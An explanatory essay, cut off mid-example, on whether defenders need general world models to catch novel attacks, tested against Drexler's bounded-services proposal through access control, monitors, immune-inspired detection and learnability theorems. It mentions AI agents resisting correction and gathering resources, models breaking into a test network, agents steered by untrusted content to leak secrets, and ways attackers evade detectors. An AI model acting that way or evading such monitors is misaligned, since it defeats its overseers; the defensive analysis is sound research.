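# Whether recognizing unanticipated attacks requires a defender with a general world model

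## The question and its terms

Systems that defend computer networks, banks and purchasing departments mostly work from a description of attacks. The description may be a written rule, a signature (a pattern that analysts extracted from an earlier attack), or a collection of past cases from which a program learned to separate harmful activity from ordinary activity. An unanticipated attack is a harmful course of action that none of the defender's rules, signatures or training examples describes, even in general form. New ransomware that trips an old rule against encrypting a whole disk is therefore not an unanticipated attack, because the rule already describes it in general form.

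A detector is any system that classifies recorded events as an attack or something else. One view in AI safety is that no detector can recognize an unanticipated attack without an open-ended model of what the actor wants and what the actions will lead to. On this view, a defender with such a model is no longer a tool with a fixed job. If this is right, it undermines a well-known proposal for keeping advanced AI manageable, which relies on tools with fixed jobs for every task, including defense.

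The question has become more pressing now that AI systems can find attacks for themselves. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into a hardened simulated company network by routes that nobody had planted. The models did original security research on the way, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Attacks in the field look more familiar so far. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found nothing novel in the weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting that autumn.

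### An example

In a hypothetical case, an account in the purchasing department of a manufacturing firm adds a new supplier, a small seller of packaging. Two days later, the account raises the limit below which an order needs only one approval from $10,000 to $20,000. It then orders $57,000 worth of packaging from the new supplier, in three parts of $19,000 each, and schedules the payments for a public holiday. Finally, it reduces how long the purchasing system keeps its logs from a year to thirty days. The account has permission for every step.

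Each step has an ordinary explanation. Prices went up, so the old limit had become inconvenient. The warehouse can take only a third of the goods at a time. The payment terms happen to run out on the holiday, and storing logs costs money. But together the steps also fit a theft in which the supplier is a shell company, the new limit and the split keep a second approver from seeing the order, the money leaves while the finance office is closed, and the log is gone by the time an auditor asks who raised the limit.

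Fraud examiners know sham suppliers and split orders well, and a detector with a rule for either would catch part of this case. The case is therefore unanticipated only for a defender whose rules and examples cover none of it.

### Many services in place of one agent

The question concerns "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a proposal by K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had assumed that it would arrive as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that has general ability and its own goals, improves itself and plans far ahead. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead described AI research as producing services, which are tasks that a system performs for a person or another program. He expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security to remain substantially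 separate systems, each of which calls on narrower ones. The collection as a whole is general because one of its services is developing new services for new tasks.

A service in this sense can be far better than any human at its task. Drexler's standard example is a system that translates text, which might do so better with deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. It is still a service because of its limits. Drexler wrote that services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, used nearly the same words as the definition. For the question about defense, it helps to define a bounded service more explicitly, as a system that does a set task with limited resources, time and permitted actions, and pursues nothing beyond that task.

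The classic worry about an AGI agent is that almost any long-range goal gives it reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist correction. Drexler argues that a task with a near end is safer because it gives no such reason. An AI translator that spent effort acquiring more computers would translate more slowly, and developers who select for speed and quality would select against it. Shah compared this to designing a racecar for speed and a bus for passengers, where optimizing hard for one job produces something ill-suited to others.

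The other reasons have to do with how people would build and connect the services. Developers can train a system centrally, freeze it, test the frozen version and only then release it, so that the thing in use is the thing they tested. Services exchange information through defined channels, which lets an overseer work out what each could know. And one service can criticize the proposals of another. A defense along these lines would spread scanning, testing and checking over many components, with people choosing the policy, and Drexler stressed that it would not presuppose a solution to the problem of giving an AGI agent the right values. (His program for such a defense, which relies on preparing for attacks long before they come, is the subject of the next section.)

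Drexler granted that the scheme carried risks. People could combine services into a full AGI agent, and agent-like behavior might also emerge from a combination without anyone intending it. Shah argued that the separation of learning from use fails if a deployed system keeps learning, or if it has an external memory it can use to plan. Shah also suspected that a single system trained end to end would eventually outperform a collection of services at most tasks, which would create a tradeoff between safety and performance.

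### The challenge, in three claims

Every service has a task that somebody set. "Find copies of this malware" is such a task, and it is easy to tell when a system has done it. "Find whatever would harm the firm" is much less clearly a task in this sense. Drexler proposed that security services recognize threats by generalizing cautiously from the worst strategies that red teams (people or programs that attack a system to test it) could devise. This proposal does not cover attacks that fall outside all of those generalizations.

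Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised a closely related difficulty in the comments on Shah's summary. Shah had suggested adding services that would estimate, among other things, how disruptive a new technology would be. Wei Dai asked how anyone would build such a service, since past technologies supply little training data and their lessons may not carry over to new social situations. A narrow system could easily miss the novel consequences. A general-purpose reasoner might catch them, but it could also replace many of the narrow services, and by then, Wei Dai thought, "we would already have moved past the CAIS world".

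Shah conceded that he could not say in detail how such services would work. He based his case on the trend of AI doing more and more complex tasks, and on the hope that hard tasks decompose into easier ones, like a tree of questions and subquestions. Wei Dai accepted the tree model but worried that the services most important for safety might be near the top of the tree or outside it.

They were discussing new technologies, and the argument transfers to attacks only with some adjustment. A technology does not study the forecaster in order to slip past the forecast, whereas an attacker may well study the detector. On the other hand, the ways of robbing one purchasing department are surely fewer than the ways in which an invention can change a society. Put in terms of attacks, the challenge runs:

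1. Recognizing an unanticipated attack requires a model of what the actor intends and what the actions will lead to.
2. That model must be general.
3. A general model brings agency with it.
4. Therefore, a defender that can recognize unanticipated attacks is not a bounded service.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and none of them follows from the one before it. Seeing this requires using the terms more strictly.

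### World models

A model of intent and consequences is a kind of world model, but people use the term "world model" for quite different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive models of how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions jointly. Zhu defines the term broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. For questions about defense, it is more useful to define a world model narrowly, as an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions.

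Zhu distinguishes passive predictors from action-conditioned models. A passive predictor learns regularities from a stream of observations. In the purchasing case, it might learn that payments cluster at the end of the month. An action-conditioned model predicts how things will change depending on what somebody does, for instance where the $57,000 will be if the payments go out on the holiday. A detector needs this second kind of prediction for the suspect's actions, but not for its own.

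A detector could also do without either. It might flag that this account has never before touched the log settings, which requires a count of past behavior but no view about anyone's purposes. Whether that refutes the claim about intent depends on what counts as recognition. The flag marks the event as unusual, and an unusual event need not be harmful. A new employee does a dozen unusual things in the first week, and a patient thief can take a year to make each step look routine. Still, if unusual events were attacks often enough in practice, a defender might not care about the difference. Experiments could partly settle this.

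Even if recognition requires a model of intent and consequences, it does not follow that the model must be general. A chess program can refute a trap that no programmer ever described, because it predicts which positions follow from which moves and chooses its own moves on the assumption that the opponent is trying to win. Its model of consequences and of a very simple intent covers only chess. A purchasing model could be similarly narrow. If it represented money, goods, suppliers, approvals and logs, plus a short list of things a dishonest employee might want, it could work out that the five steps move money to a stranger and remove the evidence, even if nobody had shown it that sequence.

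A general world model, by contrast, is not limited to variables and kinds of harm that somebody chose in advance. A model can meet this definition and still lack a great deal of knowledge. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are the obvious candidates. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. Zhu notes that this text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences.

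The narrow purchasing model has an equally obvious weak point. It would miss an attack in which the same account buys a cheaper valve for a chemical line because the valve will leak. The attacker steals no money, and the model correctly predicts a saving but has no variable for a leak. Anyone who claims that the defender needs a general model must hold that such attacks are common or serious enough to matter, and that adding another narrow model for valves could not cover them.

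### Agency

Agency is the degree to which a system has goals, the intelligence to pursue them and the means to act on the world. The actions that a system is able and permitted to take are its affordances. A general world model supplies at most the intelligence. Zhu's notation makes the gap easy to see. The environment changes according to

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action somebody takes and $e$ the particular environment. A policy, the part that selects actions, is

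$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $g$ the task. The task appears in the second formula and is absent from the first. One can know what every action would lead to and have no $g$ at all.

A predictor with arbitrarily broad knowledge could receive the five log entries, return a number between 0 and 1, and halt. Its world model would be general, but it could do nothing except output that number. Drexler treated predictive models of this type as fixed functions and argued that broad knowledge is compatible with safe, limited tasks. If he is right, the claim about generality can be true even if the claim about agency is false.

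The notation makes the matter look simpler than it is, because the world a detector has to predict includes people. To predict an embezzler's next step, a model needs something that works like the embezzler's policy, including the goal. Zhu points out that predictions of an action and of its result can both be derived from a single joint distribution over actions and future observations. A model that can predict what a competent thief would do next may therefore need very little change to produce the thief's plan. A later section takes up the dispute over whether that is already agency or only a capacity that someone else would have to activate.

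A system can have some agency and still be a bounded service, so showing that a general model brings agency would not be enough to establish the challenge's conclusion. Drexler's scheme includes task-focused agents, and Shah counts even agents that learn by trial and error as services, as long as they work in episodes of limited length. The challenge succeeds only if a general model brings enough agency to make the system act beyond its task, rather than just plan within it.

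### Three things a defender does

The premises are about recognition, which is only part of defense. Recognizing an attack means judging from what has happened that it is an attack. Preventing an attack means making it fail, whether or not anyone notices it. If the firm required one person to add a supplier and a different person to pay it, the theft in the example would stall even if no detector flagged the purchasing account. Responding means acting against a suspected attack, for instance by freezing the account or recalling the money. A firm that prevents enough attacks has less need to recognize them, so even a sound argument about recognition would not show that defense as a whole requires a general model.

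Recognition and response also put very different demands on a system, and it helps to separate three roles.

A judge scores only the record it is given. Given the five steps, it estimates how likely they are to form an attack, but it cannot obtain more information. The predictor that returns one number and halts is a judge in this sense.

An investigator chooses what to examine next. It might look up who owns the packaging company, check whether the warehouse really is short of space, or read the account's login history. These choices can matter more than how well it scores the evidence. If the record shows that the supplier's director is the purchasing clerk's brother, even a weak judge will reach the right answer, which a strong one may miss without that fact. But investigating means taking a series of actions in pursuit of an answer, and it requires access to other people's files. A defender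 can therefore acquire some agency because its record was too thin, whether its world model is narrow or general.

A responder acts against the suspected attacker, so its mistakes can harm other people. A false alarm from a judge takes some of an analyst's time, but one from a responder can stop an honest firm's payments, and an attacker who understands the responder may trigger it on purpose. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

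One system may fill all three roles, or each role may have its own system. Using separate systems does not guarantee that the whole is bounded, since, as Drexler concedes, services can add up to an agent. If the judge's score automatically triggers further work by the investigator, and the investigator's findings automatically trigger the responder, the combined system can pursue a suspect across the whole network without anyone approving any step.

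## Defenses that do not need to understand the attack

A defender can do without a model of what the attacker wants in two ways. It can refuse every action that nobody has approved, which stops new attacks without recognizing them, or it can react to anything that does not belong, which is a crude kind of recognition. Computer security has used refusal for about fifty years, and vertebrate immune systems have reacted to foreign matter for several hundred million years. Refusal makes the first premise of the challenge less important but does not refute it. The immune system, if the comparison holds, is direct evidence against that premise.

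### Refusing what nobody has approved

A default-deny policy refuses every action unless it meets conditions the designer has listed. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the rule as "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" and credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. The designer's list describes ordinary work and doesn't need to describe any attack. A new attack will fail if it needs at least one action that the list does not permit.

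Their main argument was that designers make mistakes with either kind of list, but people are more likely to notice the mistakes under default-deny. If a designer forgets to permit something that a clerk needs, the clerk complains and the designer fixes it. But when a designer forgets to prohibit something dangerous, everything works as usual, and the omission can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. A list of prohibitions omits the attacks that its designer did not anticipate.

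A companion principle, least privilege, gives every user and program only the permissions its job requires. In an airline example from the same paper, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers the agent can name, but only the boarding agent can print the full passenger list. This prevents a reservation agent from printing the list to sell it, however ingenious the plan. The system must also check every access, with no exceptions for speed or convenience.

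Permissions can change, which makes the scheme harder to apply than it sounds. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that besides asking whether a user can open a file, one must ask whether the user can change who may open it, then whether the user can change who may change that, and so on. The purchasing account in the packaging example passed the simple check because it could not place a $19,000 order on its own authority, but it would have failed the longer one because it could raise the limit that blocked the order.

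Engineers now apply these principles to AI agents, which read web pages and emails that an attacker may have written and then act through software tools. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places a monitor outside the agent and assumes the agent might attempt anything. One of its rules blocks any action that would send out a secret and that untrusted material has influenced, so the language model does not have to detect the attack. This rule is still a prohibition, and it describes in general terms the attacks it blocks. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to default-deny. Its system checks each tool call, just before it runs, against the authority that the user's request conferred. In a small adaptive search for ways around the system, none of 30 attempts to exceed that authority succeeded.

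These defenses require somebody to know what the program is for. A phone app has a fairly stable function, so its permissions can be narrow. A language model can perform so many functions that *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes it as representing all possible programs at once. Agents typically have the same access to every tool whether or not the task needs it, and nobody has solved the problem of writing the access policy. Default-deny doesn't require the defender to have a model of attacks, but somebody still needs a good model of legitimate work.

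### What a monitor can enforce

A mathematical result shows the limits of rules of this type. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program as it runs and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system security kernels are examples. Such a mechanism has a record of the current run so far, but no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

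Let $\Pi$ be the set of runs a program can produce, and let $\hat{P}$ be the test the monitor applies to a run. Schneider derived three conditions that any enforceable policy must meet.

1. The policy judges each run separately. A program complies if and only if $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ holds for every run $\sigma$ in $\Pi$.
2. No continuation can repair a violation. If a finite beginning $\tau$ fails the test, then so does every run that starts with $\tau$. The monitor needs this because the program might stop at any time, before the repair arrives.
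3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If $\sigma$ fails the test, some finite beginning of $\sigma$ already fails it.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Informally, a safety property is a rule that nothing bad ever happens, where the bad thing happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce nothing else. (A monitor that can also insert or suppress actions, rather than just halt the program, can enforce somewhat more.)

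One rule in the class is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send. This stops the theft of a file by message, regardless of who planned it or how they got control of the program. But it works only if the designer's definition of "send" covers every way of sending, and Schneider noted that some of these may lie deep inside the system. The monitor will not stop an attacker who uses a way of sending that the designer did not anticipate.

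The rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service is outside the class. The service might still come however long the customer has waited, so the seller never breaks the rule at any particular moment. A monitor can enforce the weaker rule that a paid seller does nothing except deliver, but the seller can comply with that by doing nothing at all. Businesses usually set a deadline, which turns the original rule into a safety property. Even then, a monitor may be unable to enforce it. Schneider's example was a rule that nobody should wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing.

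Other policies fail even the first condition, because no run is good or bad on its own. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with secret clearance not affect what ordinary users observe. Whether a run is acceptable depends on whether the system could also produce a run without the secret commands that looks the same to ordinary users. A limit on average response time across all runs is similar, since one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs, where each set contains all the possible runs of one system that the policy allows. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics since developed for stating such policies and the algorithms for monitoring them.

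This gives some support to a weaker version of the first premise. Some harms can't be detected from any single record, and to find them a defender needs information about what else could have happened. Schneider observed that compilers and theorem provers have this information because they analyze a program before it runs, and left open how much additional power it gives them. Such an analysis is a world model in the narrow sense, since it predicts what a program would do under various conditions, but it covers only that program and includes nothing about anyone's purposes.

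### Drexler's program

Drexler applied the idea of preparation on a much larger scale. He asked how people could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share their values, and proposed building defenses before such agents exist. His program has four parts.

Drexler's proposal begins with a design contest between highly capable AI services. Red teams search for attacks, and blue teams search for defenses that block them with an ample margin. The simulations can give the attacker a qualitative advantage and the defender an enormous quantitative one. The reason is presumably that a defense that wins under assumptions too generous to the attacker has some slack left for attacks nobody simulated. Drexler says the contest should come close, at least on paper, to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "technological completion", roughly the point at which people have developed every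 feasible technology.

Next, the defenders deploy the winning designs in advance, with more resources than they expect to need. They then maintain surveillance to establish a reliable upper limit on what untrusted actors could physically do. This step most directly avoids the need to understand intent. If inspectors know that a group cannot have more than a certain amount of some dangerous material, they do not have to know what the group is planning. Finally, security measures keep potential threats from materializing. Crude measures might require harsh limits on everyone's resources, but Drexler expected that better designs could work with milder ones.

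This scheme still requires recognition, because somebody has to decide which capabilities count as threatening. Drexler's "risk-averse generalizations" are meant to do this. If a red team wins a simulated contest with a particular set of laboratory equipment, a risk-averse rule would flag that set and any other that could plausibly do the same work, including many that belong to harmless people. The rule is deliberately broad, and a bounded service could apply it.

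Such a rule still misses any attack that depends on a quantity nobody thought to measure. The unplanted routes into AISI's hardened test network are a small warning of this. The contest also requires much general reasoning about what people might do and what would follow. Drexler's program mostly moves the general world model to an earlier stage, where people can check its conclusions before they deploy anything. That helps his case for bounded services, because the deployed defender can be simple, but it does not show that defense as a whole could do without a general model.

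The program is also about physical security, and a theft by purchase order requires no unusual physical capability. For software, Drexler pointed to seL4, an operating system with mathematically proven security guarantees, and called such guarantees "unhackable". A proof like this can establish that the system enforces the permissions people gave it, but not that they gave the right permissions.

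### The immune system as a defender

The human immune system fights off microbes that neither the patient nor any ancestor has met, without a model of how those microbes behave. It does this partly through random variation. Immune cells called T cells carry receptors that can bind to fragments of protein, and a partly random genetic process gives different cells different receptors. Many of these receptors would bind to the body's own proteins, but the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, destroys most of the T cells that carry them. The surviving cells bind mainly to foreign material.

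In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues turned this process, known as negative selection, into an algorithm for detecting changes in files. The program cuts the protected data into short strings of equal length, which together make up the "self". It then generates random strings and discards any that match the self. Two strings match if they agree in some minimum number of adjacent positions. If the minimum is two and the self contains the string 0000, the program discards the candidate 1100, which agrees with 0000 in the last two positions. The candidate 1101 agrees only in the third position, so it survives if it matches no other self string. The surviving strings become the detectors. If a detector ever matches something in the protected data, the data have changed.

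It seems as if this would take an impossible number of detectors, since almost everything is foreign. But each detector matches many strings, which makes the number manageable. Let $P_{\text{match}}$ be the probability that a detector matches a random foreign string. The probability that $N$ independent detectors all miss it is

$$P_{\text{miss}} = (1 - P_{\text{match}})^N \approx e^{-N P_{\text{match}}},$$

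and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \approx \frac{-\ln P_{\text{miss}}}{P_{\text{match}}}.$$

If each detector matches one foreign string in a thousand, and the defender will accept missing one change in a hundred, then $N \approx 4.605 / 0.001$, or about 4,605 detectors. The size of the protected data does not appear in the formula. In one test, the algorithm protected a program file of 655 strings against a real virus, and ten detectors found the infection in all 100 trials.

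#### Scaling and autoimmunity

Producing the detectors is the hard part. As the self grows, more candidates match some part of it and must be discarded. With $N_S$ self strings, the program must generate about $N / (1 - P_{\text{match}})^{N_S}$ candidates to get $N$ detectors. In the example above, a self of 1,000 strings requires about 12,500 candidates, which are easy to generate, but a self of 10,000 strings requires about 102 million. Forrest and colleagues found that the best remedy is to make matching stricter as the self grows, with $P_{\text{match}}$ near $1/N_S$. For 10,000 strings, this reduces the candidates to about 125,000, but the defender then needs ten times as many detectors because each one matches fewer strings.

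The method also requires a stable self. Forrest and colleagues recommended it for data that do not change over time, but a purchasing department changes every day. Each new supplier counts as foreign until someone regenerates the detectors. If an embezzler is already at work when that happens, the embezzlement becomes part of the self.

The immune system has a similar problem. The thymus does not eliminate every T cell that can react to the body's own tissues, and some of those that escape cause autoimmune disease. In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy the pancreatic cells that make insulin. The equivalent in a firm is a responder that blocks legitimate payments.

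#### Danger signals

Foreignness is a poor guide to harm. Food and the bacteria that help digest it are foreign but usually harmless, while a cancer grows from the body's own cells. The immune system reduces this problem because a T cell that binds its target usually also needs a second signal from another immune cell before it responds. That other cell tends to give the signal after it has encountered molecules typical of microbes or substances that damaged cells release. Immunologists call these cues danger signals, and they make the response depend on evidence of harm as well as foreignness.

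A firm could do something similar, without any theory of anyone's motives, by acting on a strange order only when stock counts also failed to match paid invoices. But signals of damage appear only after the damage has begun. A body can recover after losing many cells, whereas the packaging thief needs to succeed only once. Evolution also fixes the body's list of danger signals in advance, as whoever writes the rules does for the firm, so a new kind of harm may produce none of those signals.

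The immune system therefore refutes the strongest form of the first premise. A defender can respond to something entirely new, and often to the right things, without predicting what anyone's actions will lead to. But the immune system makes many errors, and its opponents evolve but do not study its design and plan around it. Forrest and colleagues recognized that a planner could try to evade their own algorithm by building a virus entirely out of pieces of the self. They thought this would be hard in practice, and suggested cutting the data differently on each computer so that pieces that pass on one machine would stand out on another. A thief who uses only ordinary purchasing steps follows the same strategy as such a virus writer.

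### Cohen's proof

Writers on computer viruses often cite a proof that perfect detection is impossible. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose that somebody has a procedure $D$ that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker can then write a program $V$ that runs $D$ on $V$ itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies:

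- If $D$ answers that $V$ is a virus, $V$ infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
- If $D$ answers that $V$ is not a virus, $V$ infects other programs, so it is one.

Either way $D$ is wrong, so no such procedure exists. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Watching what programs do, rather than reading their code, does not avoid this limit. Cohen wrote that the services a virus uses are "legitimate in legitimate uses". A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets the definition of a virus.

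The proof applies to defenders that understand programs as well as to mechanical scanners, so it is not evidence in favor of general models. It assumes only that $D$ is a computation that always finishes. A language model with a general world model is also a computation, and $V$ could call it just as easily.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, derives the same difficulty without a virus that consults its own detector. He starts from Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. He takes any program, prevents it from altering real files, and attaches an infection routine that starts when the program ends. The combination is a virus if and only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Rice's theorem extends the result from infection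 to any non-trivial behavior of programs, so a perfect detector of harmful programs is impossible too.

The proof is no better as an argument for giving up on narrow detectors. It guarantees only that every detector that always answers will be wrong about some programs, and as Evans points out, those might be very rare. Cohen himself showed that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus and that a suitable virus can evade any particular detector. Since both kinds of defender face the limit, the proof favors neither. (Theorems about novelty detection under changed conditions, which the next section covers, have a different basis.)

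Evans keeps a suspicious program from altering real files by redirecting everything it writes to a temporary copy and destroying the copy afterwards. The program then cannot infect anything lasting, so nobody has to answer the undecidable question of whether it would have. But a program that can make no lasting changes is not much use for most work. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy, and that people who wanted to benefit from each other's work would not accept it. Policies between isolation and unrestricted sharing have to track where information has flowed, and doing so exactly takes an impractical amount of computation. Designers therefore use cautious estimates, which tend to block more and more legitimate sharing over time.

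### Harm through permitted actions

Cohen's experiments show that attacks can succeed even when a system's access rules work as intended. In 1983 he put a virus in a new program for displaying file structures on a shared Unix computer and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five attacks he gained full control of the system within an hour, and the average was under thirty minutes. He took care not to exploit any bugs. The program had the permissions of each user who ran it. The next year he demonstrated a virus on a machine whose rules kept secret information from flowing to users with lower clearance. The virus spread from users with lower clearance to those with higher clearance, which the rules allowed.

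Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem when they wrote that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user". An AI agent can do harm even when its user is innocent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes these agents as "confused deputies", programs that hold real authority and can be tricked into using it for someone else. It proposes withholding a risky tool until there is trusted evidence that the user has authorized it. This limits the harmful actions available to an agent, but the agent can still misuse the tools its task needs. Li and colleagues found a related limit on inspecting components before an agent uses them. A safe version and a version that leaks data can produce identical evidence at inspection, so a sound inspector has to treat them alike. Their system therefore waits until the agent acts and checks the action against what the user authorized.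 This catches leaks that exceed that authorization, but not harmful actions that fall within it.

The obvious response is to tighten the rules. Schneider noted that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the looser one as well, and that the extreme case is a policy that lets no program run. The firm in the packaging theft need not go nearly that far. Besides having different people add and pay suppliers, it can bar purchasing accounts from changing approval limits and log settings. These rules place little burden on the firm and would have stopped the theft, and nobody has to form a theory about the clerk to apply them.

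The cheap valve is harder to stop this way, because buying valves and saving money are both part of the clerk's job. The firm could require an engineer to approve every part for the chemical line, but only if somebody had already thought about what a bad part might do there. An attacker who knew the rule could also look for a purchase it doesn't cover. An honest order for a cheap valve and an order for a valve that will leak can consist of the same permitted actions, by the same account, for the same price. They differ in what the buyer wants and in what happens after someone installs the valve.

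## What theorems show about detectors facing changed conditions

Unlike the order for the leaking valve, most attacks leave a record that differs from an honest one. A defender might therefore hope to catch them with a program that learns what ordinary activity looks like and flags whatever differs from it. Computer scientists call this out-of-distribution detection, and they have proved some theorems about when it can work. Other theorems assume a system that already performs well when conditions change, and derive what it must have learned.

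### No method works for every kind of novelty

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the problem with two probability distributions. Ordinary records come from $D_{\text{in}}$ and foreign ones from $D_{\text{out}}$. During training, the detector gets examples from $D_{\text{in}}$ only. In use, it gets records from the mixture

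$$D_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{out}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of foreign records, and has to say which distribution each record came from. Its risk is the share of records it gets wrong. The designer has a collection of pairs $(D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}})$ that might be the real one, but does not know which is. Detection is uniformly learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the lowest possible risk, whichever pair is real.

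Garov and Chaudhuri proved a "no free lunch" theorem that rules this out when the collection is rich enough. Roughly, it is rich enough if there are arbitrarily large sets of records for which it includes every possible split into ordinary and foreign, with any probabilities within each part.

To see the idea of the proof, suppose there are a million kinds of purchase. Half are ordinary and half are attacks, all equally common within their group, and the designer doesn't know which are which. The detector trains on 1,000 ordinary purchases, so it can recognize at most 1,000 kinds as ordinary. The examples don't help it tell the remaining kinds apart. Flagging all of them would raise a false alarm on at least 99.8% of ordinary purchases, while flagging none would miss every attack. If it flags only some, its false alarm rate and miss rate still add up to at least 99.8%, averaged over all the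 ways the million kinds could divide. More examples would help, but more kinds would cancel the improvement, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every case.

Garov and Chaudhuri showed that when records consist of continuous measurements, assuming that ordinary and foreign records never overlap is not enough to guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart. This holds even if the number of examples required may depend on which pair of ordinary and foreign distributions is real. Infinitely many pairs fit any finite set of examples but differ in how they classify the records in between. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved related impossibility theorems for detectors that must also sort ordinary records into classes. They concluded that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

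Detection becomes possible again under stronger assumptions, such as a gap of at least $\tau$ between ordinary and foreign records. Garov and Chaudhuri give a general procedure for using an assumption like this. The detector considers every pair that could have produced its examples, and accepts a record only if it is not foreign under any of them. With a gap of $\tau$, the detector accepts any record within $\tau$ of a known ordinary one and flags the rest. If the assumption is true, it never misses a foreign record, and its false alarms become rarer as it gets more examples. Detection is also possible if the probabilities vary smoothly enough from one record to the next.

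Garov and Chaudhuri think detectors may work in practice because real data often have such properties. This is less reassuring in security, because an attacker can look for records without these properties. The packaging thief in effect did this by keeping each step close to something an honest clerk might do.

The immune-inspired algorithm of Forrest and colleagues also relied on the assumption that strings which agree in enough adjacent positions belong together. A world model supplies a different kind of assumption, because it can group events by their effects. It can group a split order with a forged invoice, which look nothing alike, because both move money to a stranger. Grouping by effect is probably better against an opponent who plans. But the theorems show only that a detector needs some assumption, and assuming a gap or a smooth distribution is enough. They also concern foreign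 records, which need not be harmful.

### What a robust detector must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) provides the strongest formal support for the claim that recognizing unanticipated attacks requires a world model. It examines what a system must have learned if it makes good decisions under a wide range of distribution shifts, meaning changes in the conditions that produce its data.

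They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. They add a decision $D$, which the system makes after observing some of the variables, and a utility $U$, which scores the result. Regret is how much worse a policy $\pi$ does, on average, than the best policy $\pi^*$ in the same conditions:

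$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

Richens and Everitt represent a shift as an intervention on the variables. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others. It might fix the variable at some value, add a constant to it, or turn every yes into a no. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with a set probability. Local interventions can be defined without knowing which variables cause which, so the proof can use them without assuming the causal structure it is supposed to recover.

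The theorems need two further assumptions. The decision must not influence anything that goes on to affect the utility, and the best policy must depend on the conditions. (If one fixed rule were best everywhere, a system could follow it without learning anything.)

1. Theorem 1 concerns a system that makes the best possible decisions under every mixture of local interventions. From its policies alone, one can work out the whole causal network over the direct and indirect causes of the utility, including the arrows and the probabilities.
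2. Theorem 2 allows regret of up to $\delta$ in each set of conditions. One can then work out an approximate network, whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Some weak causal links may be missing from it.

Both hold for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as those where a variable affects the spread of the score but never its average.

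Classification satisfies the assumption about decisions. The decision is a label, the utility measures whether the label is right, and labeling a finished order as theft does not change whether it was theft. The theorems therefore cover a detector that only labels orders, but not one that also freezes accounts, because freezing an account changes how much money the firm loses. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. A detector that only labels orders could also fall outside the theorems if thieves learned its labels and changed their plans in response.

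### An example with two variables

Let $X = 1$ if a supplier is a shell company and $Y = 1$ if the firm loses its money on the order. A detector either flags the order or passes it. It scores 1 for flagging a loss or passing an order without a loss, and 0 otherwise. To keep the example small, the detector sees nothing about individual orders, but somebody tells it what the conditions are. The true probabilities are

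$$P(X{=}1) = 0.05, \quad P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.8, \quad P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0) = 0.1.$$

An outsider who knows the scoring rule can recover all three numbers by watching what an optimal detector does as the conditions change.

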